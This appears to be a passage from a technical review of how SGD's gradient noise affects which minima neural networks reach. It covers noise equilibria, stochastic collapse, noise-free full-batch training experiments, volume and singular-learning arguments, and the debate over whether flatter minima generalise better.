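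Setting the derivatives of tr Σ to zero gives aⱼ⁴ = 2sⱼ²/(s₁² + s₂²). With equal noise, a₁ = a₂ = 1 and the trace is 8, which is also its minimum, so Δ is zero. Noise variances of 100 and 1 give the following results.

| | Flattest solution | Solution with least gradient noise |
|---|---|---|
| Weights into and out of the hidden unit for the noisy output | 1 and 1 | 1.19 and 0.84 |
| Weights into and out of the hidden unit for the other output | 1 and 1 | 0.38 and 2.67 |
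| tr Σ | 404 | 313 |
| tr H | 8 | 18.7 |
| Largest eigenvalue of H | 2 | 8.5 |

Here Δ is 10.7, more than the task requires. A variance ratio of 4 would raise the trace only to 8.5, while a ratio of 10,000 would raise it to 146. Multiplying both variances by the same factor does not change the selected solution.

Let κ be the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_ε. Xu and colleagues prove that, in general, the trace lies between c₁D√κ and c₂Dκ, where c₁ and c₂ depend on the inputs and on V. In the two-output example, the trace grows as √κ.

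### How the noise changes the weights

The movement towards the sharper solution can be followed one hidden unit at a time. Let w_in and w_out be the unit's incoming and outgoing weights, and g_in and g_out their batch gradients. One step of SGD changes |w_out|² − |w_in|² by exactly

η²(|g_out|² − |g_in|²)

because the other terms cancel, as they did for x² − y² on the curve xy = 1. At the flattest solution, the hidden unit for the less noisy output has an average squared gradient of 101 in its outgoing weights and only 2 in its incoming weights. Most of the 101 comes from the weight that joins this unit to the noisy output. That weight is zero, but its gradient is the noisy output's error multiplied by the unit's activation. The outgoing weights therefore grow relative to the incoming ones, which reduces the activation, until both averages are 14.2.

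Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024) call such a point a noise equilibrium in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, and derive it from the conventional SDE for a broad class of symmetries. They prove that, as long as the noise does not vanish, each line of symmetric solutions has exactly one equilibrium, possibly infinitely far away, and that SGD tends to move towards it. Their condition gives the same trace of 18.7 in the two-output example, without assuming that SGD minimises the modified loss. In their experiments with two-layer linear networks, SGD ended near the predicted equilibrium, while full-batch gradient descent from the same starting point ended more than an order of magnitude away.

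Movement towards the equilibrium can also reduce sharpness if training starts at a sharper point. In one of Ziyin and colleagues' experiments, SGD diverged at a learning rate of 0.008 but remained stable at that rate after 5,000 steps at 0.001, because the noise had lowered the trace during those steps. We can therefore infer little about the optimiser from a rise or fall in sharpness during training without considering where training started.

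Weight decay favours a different balance, in which incoming and outgoing weights have equal lengths. In the two-output example, the trace is proportional to the sum of squared weights, so weight decay moves SGD back towards the flattest solution.

### What the selection rule assumes

Xu and colleagues assume their selection rule rather than deriving it from SGD's dynamics. The derivations of the modified loss cover a single step or a short epoch, not a long run, and for noise other than label noise, the modified loss can disagree with the slow SDE. For the linear network, the noise equilibrium supports the rule, but there is no equivalent result for networks without that network's symmetry.

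The theory also requires a small learning rate. In the two-output example, full-batch gradient descent is stable at the flattest solution for η below 1, but at the selected solution only for η below about 0.24. At larger learning rates, instability would stop SGD from reaching the selected solution. *Neural Thermodynamics* (Ziyin, Xu and Chuang, 2025) reports a late phase of sharpening in which gradient noise increased, the opposite of what the leading term of the modified loss predicts.

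*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* concludes instead that SGD exponentially favours minima that are flat by its Fisher-based measure. Its closed formula assumes that all relevant eigenvalues are equal. Rescaling the layers of a linear network changes H and the Fisher matrix in matching ways, which leaves the measure unchanged. The measure therefore cannot explain which of the rescaled solutions SGD selects.

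### Tests on trained networks

Xu and colleagues first tested a three-layer linear network with two outputs. With label noise of standard deviation 10 in both outputs, SGD converged to the minimum trace of 12. With standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, the trace rose during training, and their formula gives a final value of about 258.

They then trained small nonlinear networks, including multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, fully connected networks with activation functions), recurrent networks and a transformer with one attention layer. In most of these tests, a student network with 4 hidden units learned from the noisy outputs of a teacher with 100. They also trained an MLP with 128 hidden units on MNIST, adding noise to the label vectors. In every architecture, with both squared error and cross-entropy, more unequal noise led to a larger trace of H. The trace levelled off when the noise was very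 unequal, which they attribute to training runs that were too short.

These comparisons make the noise unequal by reducing it in some outputs, so they also lower the total amount of noise. In the two-output tests, the total variance is halved. The total doesn't affect which solution is selected in the linear theory, but it might in a nonlinear network, where weaker noise could also mean less flattening.

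Partway through training the linear network, Xu and colleagues switched from small batches to full-batch gradient descent, and the trace stopped rising. This isolates the role of sampling more directly and shows that the effect differs from the progressive sharpening seen in full-batch training.

Xu and colleagues suggest that unequal noise may also sharpen language models, since a word such as "the" is much easier to predict than most nouns. They did not test this on a language model, and it is doubtful in theory, because Σ equals H when a model's word probabilities match the true ones, however much the predictability of words varies. Unequal predictability would therefore have to act through the remaining errors in the model's probabilities. The MNIST test does not meet the condition for this equality because its noisy labels are vectors of random proportions, not classes drawn from the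 model's probabilities.

### Collapse to a simpler network

Noise can also draw SGD towards solutions in which part of the network is redundant. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, study invariant sets, which are sets of parameter values that SGD never leaves once it is inside, whatever the batches. Two kinds are common:

- **Vanishing neurons.** If a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights are all zero, and its activation function is zero at zero, all their gradients are zero.
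- **Identical neurons.** If two neurons in a layer have the same incoming and outgoing parameters, they receive the same gradients and stay identical.

Near such a set, a step of SGD multiplies a small distance from it by about 1 − ηξ, where ξ is the curvature of the batch's loss in that direction. Let λ be the average of ξ, and v its variance between single examples. In one dimension, Chen and colleagues' condition for the set to attract SGD is

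λ + ηv/(2B) > 0

The noise term is never negative, so noise can make a set attractive even when moving away from it lowers the training loss (λ < 0). Suppose λ = −0.1 and individual examples have curvatures of 0.9 and −1.1, so that v = 1. With η = 0.5, full-batch gradient descent multiplies the distance from the set by 1.05 per step and moves away. SGD with one example per batch multiplies it by 0.55 or 1.55, and one step of each leaves 85% of the original distance. With η = 0.1, the two factors are 0.91 and 1.11, their product is 1.01, and SGD moves away.

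In several dimensions, the directions away from the set can behave differently, and Chen and colleagues give only a sufficient condition for attraction.

Unlike drift along the minimiser manifold, collapse can raise the training loss. On ½(xy − 1)², the point (0, 0) corresponds to a vanished neuron and has a loss of ½. This point attracts SGD only if the learning rate η times the variance of the label errors exceeds 2. With errors of ±½ and η = 0.01, this product is 0.0025, so SGD stays near the curve xy = 1.

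Chen and colleagues looked for collapse in VGG-16 and ResNet-18 image classifiers and found large groups of nearly identical neurons. Higher learning rates generally left fewer independent neurons. The condition predicts that smaller batches strengthen collapse, as higher learning rates do, but the observed effect of batch size was complex. The learning-rate result alone cannot separate the effect of noise from that of step size.

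Ziyin (2023), in *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning*, ran a cleaner test by removing the symmetry. Without weight decay, strong gradient noise led a matrix factorisation model to lower-rank solutions. When a residual connection broke the model's rotation symmetry, the solutions kept full rank.

Weight decay can produce the same kind of collapse, because its strength adds to λ. *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization* (2024) distinguishes this from collapse caused by noise at a high ratio of learning rate to batch size. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, Ziyin found blocks of similarly behaving neurons with weight decay but rarely without it. Redundant neurons in an ordinary training run are therefore not enough to show an effect of noise.

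### What collapse removes

Collapse removes weak patterns first. Chen and colleagues show that when a two-layer linear network learns from a noisy teacher, SGD fails to learn any pattern whose strength in the data is below half the learning rate times the squared noise amplitude. Some of these patterns become learnable when the learning rate drops, but SGD needs time to move away from the invariant set. Stopping before then avoids fitting patterns that come mostly from noise in the data. A rare but real pattern could be lost in the same way.

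They tested this explanation on image classifiers by reducing the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 at different times. Training loss and test accuracy had levelled off by 10,000 steps, but keeping the high rate longer still improved the final test accuracy and left fewer independent neurons. Because the accuracy gain and the loss of independent neurons occurred together, the experiment does not show that collapse caused the improvement.

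The lost capacity can matter if the task changes, because gradients cannot separate neurons that have become exactly identical. Ziyin trained linear models on a series of tasks and found that those with a rescaling symmetry gradually lost their ability to learn, while an ordinary linear model did not. Adding random noise directly to the gradients restored this ability. Unlike minibatch noise, this noise does not vanish on the invariant set, so it can push the parameters out again.

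## Experiments that take the noise away

Researchers have trained image classifiers without sampling noise to almost the same accuracy as SGD. The much lower accuracy of full-batch training with standard settings therefore may not show that noise selects better solutions. Some researchers have also replaced gradient training with random guessing to see how much of the selection comes from the architecture.

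### What would count as evidence

Noise is necessary for a result if no procedure can achieve it without noise, so a single noise-free run that achieves the result shows that noise is not necessary. Noise is sufficient if adding it to a full-batch run, with nothing else changed, produces the result. Noise is helpful if removing it at fixed settings makes the result worse, even if some other change could compensate.

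The effect of removing noise can differ for training speed, test accuracy and the solution reached. Two runs with the same test accuracy may have stopped at different minima. Researchers can also detect an effect of noise on the solution without comparing accuracy. For example, when Xu and colleagues switched a linear network to full-batch training, its sharpness stopped rising.

Keeping the other settings fixed when the batch size changes is also difficult. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so one pass takes about 390 steps with batches of 128 but only one step with the full batch. A full-batch run therefore takes far fewer steps if the number of passes is fixed, or processes far more examples if the number of steps is fixed. The best learning rate usually changes too.

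### Full-batch training that matches SGD

In *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with full batches and changed the procedure until it matched a well-tuned SGD run. Each full-batch row in the table keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Run | Steps | Training loss | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
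| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 0.0017 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, SGD's settings | 300 | 0.52 | 75.42% |
| More steps, higher peak learning rate | 3,000 | 0.035 | 87.36% |
| Gradient clipping | 3,000 | 0.0017 | 93.85% |
| Gradient penalty over blocks of 128, doubled learning rate | 3,000 | 0.0016 | 95.54% |
| Penalty over blocks of 32 | 3,000 | 0.0016 | 95.68% |

Gradient clipping shortens any gradient longer than a set limit, here 0.25, without changing its direction. This limits how far one step can move the parameters and makes training more stable, although sudden jumps in the loss still occur.

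Most of the original accuracy gap had little to do with which minimum each method reached, because the first full-batch run had not fitted its training data after 300 steps. Longer training and clipping brought its training loss down to SGD's level and closed about nine-tenths of the gap. The remaining 1.85 percentage points separate two networks that fit the training data equally well, so only this part could reflect SGD reaching a better minimum.

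The only randomness left in the table's runs came from flipping and cropping the training images at random at every step. Without this augmentation, the full-batch method reached 89.17%, while SGD reached 84.32% at its default settings and 90.07% after Geiping and colleagues doubled its learning rate. They also made a fixed dataset with ten altered copies of each image, which gives the benefit of augmentation without new random changes at each step. On this dataset, a single full-batch run reached 95.11%, and SGD averaged 95.20%. Accuracy above 95% on this task therefore doesn't require gradient noise.

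The randomness of the batches matters little, even in small-batch training. When SGD used the same batches in the same order on every pass, accuracy fell only to 95.25%. Most of this drop came from batch normalisation, which rescales signals using statistics of the current batch. With a form of normalisation that doesn't use batch statistics, accuracy was 94.44% with fixed batches and 94.55% with shuffled ones. Training on fixed batches still has gradient noise in the sense used here, because the gradient of each batch differs from the full gradient.

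Adding simple noise to full-batch training did not restore SGD's accuracy. One kind of noise lowered full-batch accuracy from 75% to 61%, and another, proportional to the gradient, raised it only to 79%. Li, Malladi and Arora nearly matched SGD's accuracy by adding Gaussian noise with the same covariance as SGD's noise. Noise can therefore be sufficient, but its directions and size matter.

### Whether the penalty replaces the noise

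The last step in the table adds a penalty that Smith and colleagues derived from SGD's own behaviour. It divides the training set into fixed blocks and adds

(η/4) · average over blocks of ‖∇L_block‖²

to the loss. This average is ‖∇L‖² plus the variance of the gradient noise that SGD would have with the same blocks as batches, so the penalty covers both extra terms in SGD's modified loss. Full-batch training with this penalty has no random fluctuation, but it includes the average effect that theory attributes to the noise.

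The experiment therefore refutes the claim that training needs noisy steps, but it leaves open whether noise produces SGD's last two percentage points. Geiping and colleagues similarly describe noise as an intermediate factor whose benefits other methods can supply.

Two comparisons support this reading. Adding the penalty to SGD changed its accuracy only from 95.70% to 95.81%, as expected if SGD already has the effect. Using blocks of 32 instead of 128 increases the noise variance in the penalty about fourfold, and at a peak learning rate of 0.4 this raised full-batch accuracy from 94.70% to 94.97%. Smaller blocks did not help without the penalty, so the gain did not come from batch normalisation. The gain is small, however, and much of the benefit may come from the part of the penalty that depends on the full gradient.

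Another objection is that the full-batch method received extra tuning. Geiping and colleagues reply that researchers have spent years tuning standard settings for small batches. Their method also reached about 95% accuracy with any peak learning rate from 0.4 to 1.6. It transferred without changes to ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121, where it slightly outperformed SGD. On VGG-16 it needed a different clipping limit and reached 93.9%, compared with 94.4% for SGD. These results make it unlikely that the method matches SGD only under one lucky combination of settings, although all come from CIFAR-10.

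### The volume argument

According to the volume hypothesis, good solutions take up most of the parameter space that fits the data, so almost any method of finding a fit will find a good one. This would explain why full-batch training and SGD can perform equally well, since neither would need to favor good solutions.

Suppose each of a network's ten weights can take ten values. If a function requires particular values for three weights and the other seven can take any value, 10⁷ settings compute it. A function that requires particular values for six weights has only 10⁴ settings. Guessing weights at random therefore produces the first function 1,000 times as often, although both may fit the training data perfectly.

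The argument also gives a bound on the error. Suppose a fraction p of all settings computes the true function, so these settings fit any training set. A setting that is wrong on at least a fraction ε of inputs fits n independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. Among all settings that fit the data, the expected share of such bad ones is therefore at most

(1 − ε)ⁿ / p

With p = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 0.1, the bound is below 0.1% for 200 examples. For 100 examples it exceeds 1, so it is uninformative. The number of examples needed grows with ln(1/p), not directly with the number of parameters.

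With continuous weights, an exact function may occupy no volume at all, because any small change in the weights alters it. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, solve this problem by showing that a small network can remain accurate while its weights vary within narrow ranges. They consider a large ReLU network with W units in each of D layers, and draw its weights uniformly from all settings that fit the data to within a tolerance τ. If a network of width w and depth d can represent the target closely enough, the probability of an error larger than τ on a new input is at most of order

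wdWD/n

with high probability, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dimensions of the input and output. The formula reflects how many weights the small network restricts. Its w units in each layer receive signals from up to W units, so about wWD weights must stay in narrow ranges while the rest are nearly free. The extra factor d allows for small changes that grow from layer to layer. With W = 1,000, D = 10, w = 10 and d = 3, the product wdWD is 300,000, while the large network has more than 9 million weights.

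Madhow and Wang also consider the case where someone corrupts some of the training labels. The error bound then grows with the width times the fraction of corrupted labels. At a width of 1,000, even 1% of corrupted labels makes this product 10, so the bound gives no guarantee. Their theorem shows that good performance on new data does not always require an optimiser that favours some minima over others, but it doesn't describe which minima SGD reaches.

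Volume and noise can favour different points even on the curve xy = 1. Drawing x and y uniformly between 0 and 10 and keeping only pairs with xy very close to 1 spreads ln x almost evenly between −2.3 and 2.3. Half of these solutions have a Hessian trace above 10.1. SGD with fresh label noise instead drifts to (1, 1), where the trace is 2.

### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, refines the volume argument by measuring how fast the volume around a solution shrinks as the permitted loss falls. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε, and ignoring logarithmic factors,

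V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

where λ is called the learning coefficient (in this section, λ is not an eigenvalue). A smaller λ means that more volume remains at low loss. With one parameter, the loss θ² gives λ = ½ and θ⁴ gives λ = ¼. At ε = 10⁻⁴, the permitted range of θ has length 0.02 for θ² and 0.2 for θ⁴. At ε = 10⁻⁸, the second range is 100 times as long as the first.

In Bayesian statistics, the posterior gives each parameter setting a probability based on its prior probability and how well it explains the data. After n examples, the posterior probability of a region is roughly proportional to

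exp(−nL) · n^(−λ)

where L is the lowest expected loss in the region. A region with higher loss can therefore win if its λ is small enough. Suppose region A has a loss 0.001 higher than region B, but its λ is lower by 2. With 10,000 examples, the lower λ is worth 2 ln n ≈ 18 in the exponent and the higher loss costs 10, so A is more probable. With 100,000 examples, the lower λ is worth 23 and the loss costs 100, so B is more probable. The theory thus predicts a switch from simpler to more accurate solutions as the data grow.

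On a smooth minimiser manifold with k curved directions, λ equals k/2 everywhere, so it does not distinguish between the solutions. λ differs at singular points, such as where the surface crosses itself or a curved direction becomes flat. The theorems on slow drift usually exclude such points by assuming a smooth manifold with a fixed number of curved directions. Singular learning theory covers them, but it describes the Bayesian posterior rather than the path of an optimiser. Its relevance to SGD depends on whether SGD finds solutions with about the same probability as the posterior assigns to them.

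### Comparing SGD with the posterior

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard and colleagues estimated how often SGD converged to each function that fits the training data, using several standard networks and datasets. They compared this frequency with the function's posterior probability. The two were strongly correlated, and SGD mostly converged to a tiny fraction of functions that had high posterior probability. They concluded that SGD is not the main source of the preference for simple functions, although it causes second-order differences.

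Their estimate of the posterior relies on an approximation for infinitely wide networks that does not apply to networks used in practice, according to Peleg and Hein (2024) in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*.

*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) showed that the conventional SDE model of SGD would sample from a posterior-like distribution if the gradient noise were the same everywhere and in every direction, and from the posterior itself at one particular noise strength. Real gradient noise does not meet these conditions. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* instead adjusted SGD's settings to approximate the posterior around a single optimum, so it does not explain which optimum SGD reaches.

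Volume can also affect the outcome without any gradient noise. A random starting point is more likely to fall in a large basin than in a small one, and full-batch gradient descent would then go to that basin's minimum. A match between SGD and the posterior is therefore evidence that the architecture matters, but it does not show what noise contributes.

### Separating the architecture from the optimiser

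In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang and colleagues (2023) compared SGD with Guess and Check, which draws random weights until a network classifies every training example correctly. They reported similar accuracy for the two methods at equal loss, after adjusting the loss for the size of the weights. They concluded that good performance comes mainly from the architecture and that SGD's bias is secondary.

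Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison between guessing and SGD, and traced the similar results to SGD's initial weights. With each method, they trained 2,000 small classifiers on 16 images to distinguish the digits 0 and 7. When SGD's initial weights were drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had done, the average test accuracy was 82.8% for guessing and 83.6% for SGD. With a standard initialisation, SGD reached 96.3%, while the accuracy of guessing hardly changed.

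Large initial weights stop SGD early. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying all the weights in one layer by five also multiplies the output by five but leaves the predicted class unchanged. Doing this in five layers multiplies the output by 3,125, which raises a correctly classified example's margin from 0.01 to 31 and lowers its loss from about 0.69 to almost zero. The example's gradient nearly vanishes, so SGD stops before increasing the distance between the examples and the decision boundary. Guessing is unaffected because it depends only on the predicted classes.

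Peleg and Hein also ran SGD starting from networks found by guessing. These networks already classified every training image correctly, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case. This is strong evidence that the optimiser adds a useful bias beyond the effect of volume.

Peleg and Hein separated the effects of the optimiser from those of the architecture by changing the network's size. Making the network wider improved SGD but not guessing, so they attribute the benefit of width to the optimiser. Adding layers made guessing less accurate, while SGD's accuracy stayed the same or fell, so they attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. They do not claim that depth is harmful when more data are available.

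Guessing is feasible only for tiny training sets. A random classifier fits 16 binary labels about once in 65,000 attempts, and 32 labels about once in 4 billion. The results may therefore not carry over to large datasets. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of noise, because guessing replaces gradient training entirely. SGD used batches of two images, and full-batch gradient descent from the same starting points might have improved the networks just as much.

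### Training in a single pass

When training uses each example only once, noise seems to affect how fast training goes more than where it ends up. Vyas and colleagues found no implicit-bias advantage for small batches in this setting. They compared it with repeated passes over smaller datasets, using two image classifiers and GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters. (Their "single-pass" runs on ImageNet made ten passes with random augmentation.) With repeated passes, large-batch runs improved faster at first but levelled off at a higher test loss than small-batch runs. In single-pass training, large-batch runs stayed ahead at every step.

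Vyas and colleagues tested whether the noisy runs had taken a different path by raising the batch size of a GPT-2 run from 64 to 512 after 60% of training. The loss fell quickly and then followed, with a delay, the curve of a run that had used the larger batch from the start. Reducing the batch size had the opposite effect.

They also compared the probabilities the models gave each possible answer. After a noisy run switched to large batches, its predictions differed from those of a low-noise run with the same loss about as much as predictions differed between two low-noise runs with different random starts. The earlier noise therefore had no detectable effect on these predictions beyond ordinary variation between runs.

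That variation could still hide important differences. Models with different random starts may give similar answers on average but behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, which this test did not cover. The experiment also removed the extra noise before the comparison, so it does not show what persistent noise would do in a much longer run.

Weight decay still improved some single-pass runs, so regularisation can help even when there are no repeated examples to overfit. The lack of repetition therefore does not by itself explain the result for noise.

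### Noise and Adam's advantage over SGD

Adam usually trains transformers much faster than SGD. Jingzhao Zhang and colleagues (2020) suggested that heavy-tailed gradient noise causes the gap, because rare, very large errors disrupt SGD more than Adam. If so, the gap should shrink as the batch grows and disappear with the full batch.

Kunstner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap*, tested whether noise explains Adam's advantage over SGD on three language tasks and two image tasks. They increased the batch size in several steps up to the full dataset and tuned the learning rate separately at each size. On the language tasks, the gap in training loss between the two optimizers remained with full batches and often grew, so Adam's advantage does not require noise. Larger batches helped Adam make more progress per step but hardly helped SGD.

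Sign descent, called SignSGD when the batches are random, closed most of the gap when run with full batches. With small batches it was sometimes worse than SGD. These results agree with the SDE for SignSGD, in which parameters with weak gradients move at full speed when there is no noise but slow down when noise dominates.

Noise still matters for the design of Adam. With small batches, Adam outperformed sign descent, which suggests that Adam's running averages make sign-like steps more reliable. Kunstner and colleagues also could not run full-batch training for as many steps as normal training. They used constant learning rates and focused on training loss, so the results explain differences in training speed better than differences between the solutions reached.

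### Language models with a batch size of one

Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) tested the opposite extreme, where noise is strongest, in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*. They trained a model with 30 million parameters on 600 million tokens of text, using batch sizes from 1 to 4,096 sequences. After careful tuning, SGD, Adam, Muon and Adafactor (a version of Adam that uses less memory) all did best with the smallest batch. Their final losses were close together at that size and differed more as the batch grew, the same pattern Kunstner and colleagues had found on language tasks.

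Earlier work had reported poor or unstable training with small batches. Marek and colleagues traced much of this to keeping β₂ fixed. With β₂ = 0.95, a squared gradient loses half its influence on Adam's average v after about 13.5 steps. That is about 6,900 sequences for a batch of 512, but fewer than 14 for a batch of one. To keep the averaging period the same in tokens, they set

new β₂ = (old β₂)^(new batch size / old batch size)

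which gives 0.9999 for a batch of one. This closely matches the rule for β₂ that Malladi and colleagues derived from Adam's SDE, but the learning rate did not follow their square-root rule. When the batch grew from 1 to 1,024, the best learning rate rose about threefold instead of 32-fold.

Marek and colleagues found that, on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, SGD without momentum at batch size one matched AdamW at batch size 512 with its usual settings. Adam and Adafactor at batch size one did better than AdamW. However, the researchers tried four learning rates for SGD and did not tune AdamW at this size. When they tuned every optimiser's learning rate on a 124-million-parameter model, Adam and Adafactor at batch size one only equalled AdamW, and SGD was slightly worse.

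These results are consistent with the finding by Vyas and colleagues that large batches do better in a single pass. That study compared runs after equal numbers of steps, whereas Marek and colleagues compared them after equal amounts of text. On the same text, a batch of one allows 512 times as many steps as a batch of 512. Marek and colleagues suggest that large batches need large steps, which move the optimiser to regions where the current gradient no longer predicts well how the loss changes. This explanation does not depend on a preference for flatter minima.

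It also offers another explanation for the 2026 language-model experiments of Cattaneo and Shigida, in which a higher β₂ worked better with small batches and a lower one with large batches. They had predicted this reversal from the effect of noise on sharpness. But keeping the averaging period fixed in tokens also requires a higher β₂ for smaller batches, so we cannot tell from the reversal in validation loss alone which explanation is correct.

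## Whether flatter solutions generalise better

Two solutions can make identical predictions but differ greatly in sharpness, so a training method that finds flatter solutions does not necessarily find better ones. Early experiments on image and speech classifiers linked flatness to accuracy, but larger studies have found the link unreliable. Flatness has a clearer benefit when someone later changes the model's parameters, for example by fine-tuning the model on new data or storing it at lower precision.

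### The flat-minima hypothesis

In 1997, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber described a flat minimum as a large connected region of parameter settings with nearly constant error. The usual argument for preferring such minima is that their parameters can be specified less precisely, which shortens the model's description, and models with short descriptions tend to do better on new data. Because the loss rises with the square of an error in a parameter, a curvature 100 times higher requires ten times finer precision, or about 3.3 more binary digits for that parameter.

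Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, provided influential experimental support for the idea that flatter solutions generalise better. They trained six classifiers with Adam, using batches of either 256 examples or 10% of the training set. They trained each classifier from five random starting points with each batch size, continuing until the loss stopped improving. To measure sharpness, they searched for the highest loss in a small box around each solution, in which each parameter θᵢ could change by up to 0.001(|θᵢ| + 1). The table gives the rise in loss as a percentage of one plus the loss at the solution.

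| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| AlexNet type, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 28.6 | 707 |
| VGG type, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| AlexNet type, CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 46.5% | 29.9 | 259 |
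| VGG type, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 12.8 | 422 |

Large batches led to sharper solutions and lower test accuracy in every case, but a larger rise in sharpness did not always come with a larger drop in accuracy. On MNIST, sharpness rose about 170-fold and accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, while for the VGG-type network on CIFAR-100, sharpness rose 33-fold and accuracy fell by 5.3 points.

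Keskar and colleagues also started large-batch runs from different points in a small-batch run. The runs that started early reached sharp solutions with low accuracy, while those that started late enough reached flatter, more accurate ones. They concluded that gradient noise pushes small-batch training out of sharp basins and into a flat one, where large-batch training can then settle.

However, the large-batch runs also made far fewer updates per pass through the data. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), a survey, describes later work that attributed the accuracy gap to this difference and closed it by adjusting the number of updates. Geiping and colleagues likewise matched SGD's accuracy with full-batch training after changing the procedure. The use of Adam is another possible cause, since its moving averages can push large-batch training towards sharper regions even without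 noise.

One of Keskar and colleagues' own experiments shows that a sharp solution can be as accurate as one from small-batch training. When they randomly flipped, rotated and shifted the training images, the large-batch VGG-type network reached 90.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 89.8% for small batches. Its sharpness was still 469, about 54 times that of the small-batch solution trained without these changes.

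### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that the sharpness of a ReLU network can change while its output stays the same. A ReLU unit outputs max(0, z), so multiplying its input z by 10 multiplies its output by 10. Dividing the next layer's weights on that output by 10 then restores the original result.

For example, a network with one hidden unit might compute w₂·max(0, w₁u) for an input u. The weights w₁ = w₂ = 1 give the same output for every input as the weights w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1. If the only training example has input 1 and target 1, the Hessian differs between the two as follows.

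| Weights | First row of H | Second row of H | Trace of H |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 |
| (10, 0.1) | (0.01, 1) | (1, 100) | 100.01 |

In larger layers, the same rescaling divides the first layer's block of the Hessian by 100 and multiplies the second layer's block by 100. By choosing a large enough factor, Dinh and colleagues can make the largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large at any minimum with a non-zero Hessian.

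Measuring flatness by the volume of the surrounding low-loss region does not solve the problem. Dinh and colleagues prove that this volume is infinite for every minimum of a two-layer ReLU network in which neither layer is zero, so by this measure all these minima are equally flat. In the one-unit example, the settings where w₁w₂ is within 0.01 of 1 form a strip that narrows as w₁ grows. Its area between w₁ = 1 and w₁ = X is 0.02 ln X, which grows without limit as X increases.

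The objection refutes the claim that only flat solutions can generalise well, but it does not show that training reaches the sharp copies. Full-batch gradient descent cannot settle at (10, 0.1) if the learning rate is above 0.02, and fresh label noise would move SGD away from that point. Sharpness could therefore still predict accuracy among the solutions that training finds.

### Measures that allow for rescaling

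Kwon and colleagues responded to the objection in 2021 with adaptive sharpness, which measures changes relative to the size of each parameter. It is the largest rise in loss when the vector of relative changes eᵢ/θᵢ has length at most ρ. If the relative changes are random instead, with standard deviation ρ, the average rise near a minimum is about

½ρ² · (H₁₁θ₁² + H₂₂θ₂² + …)

In the one-unit example, the sum in brackets is w₂²w₁² + w₁²w₂², which equals 2 for both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

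Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, show that adaptive sharpness is also unchanged by the main weight rescalings in residual networks and vision transformers, but it still depends on the scale of a classifier's outputs. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up the weights of its last layer lowers both the cross-entropy loss and the sharpness without changing any predicted class. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also measured sharpness after dividing the outputs for each example by the standard deviation of those outputs.

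Every flatness measure still depends on some arbitrary choice of parameters. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) calls the general problem unsolved, because other rescalings, such as those of single neurons, can still change the measures. Adaptive sharpness stays the same when neurons are rescaled, but it can change when they are rotated. In the two-unit network with output x₁y₁ + x₂y₂, the settings (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0.71, 0.71, 0.71, 0.71), written as (x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂), compute the same function. The trace of H is 2 at both settings, but the adaptive sum is 2 at the first and 1 at the second.

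### Large correlation studies

A large 2020 study by Jiang and colleagues supported the hypothesis. According to Andriushchenko and colleagues, it found that sharpness correlated strongly with generalisation in classifiers trained with many different settings on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Dziugaite and colleagues later objected that the study's method could hide cases in which a measure fails to predict generalisation.

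Andriushchenko and colleagues extended the tests to larger datasets and to transformers. They examined models trained from scratch on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, some their own and some existing, as well as CLIP fine-tuned on images and BERT fine-tuned on language. They compared only models with the same architecture and measured sharpness on the same training examples. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of model pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A value of 0.6 means that 80% of pairs are in the same order under both measures.

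One test used 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet with different amounts of weight decay, data augmentation and dropout (randomly switching off units during training). The correlation between worst-case adaptive sharpness and test error was either close to zero or negative, in which case flatter models tended to make more errors. In several settings, sharper models consistently made fewer errors on shifted data, such as altered versions of the ImageNet test set. These results count against using sharpness to choose between models, even with a measure that accounts for rescaling.

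Andriushchenko and colleagues found that sharpness correlated more strongly with training settings such as the learning rate than with accuracy. This could explain why earlier studies disagreed. Even if sharpness has no effect on error, the two will be positively correlated across runs where raising the learning rate lowers both, and negatively correlated where raising it further lowers sharpness but increases error.

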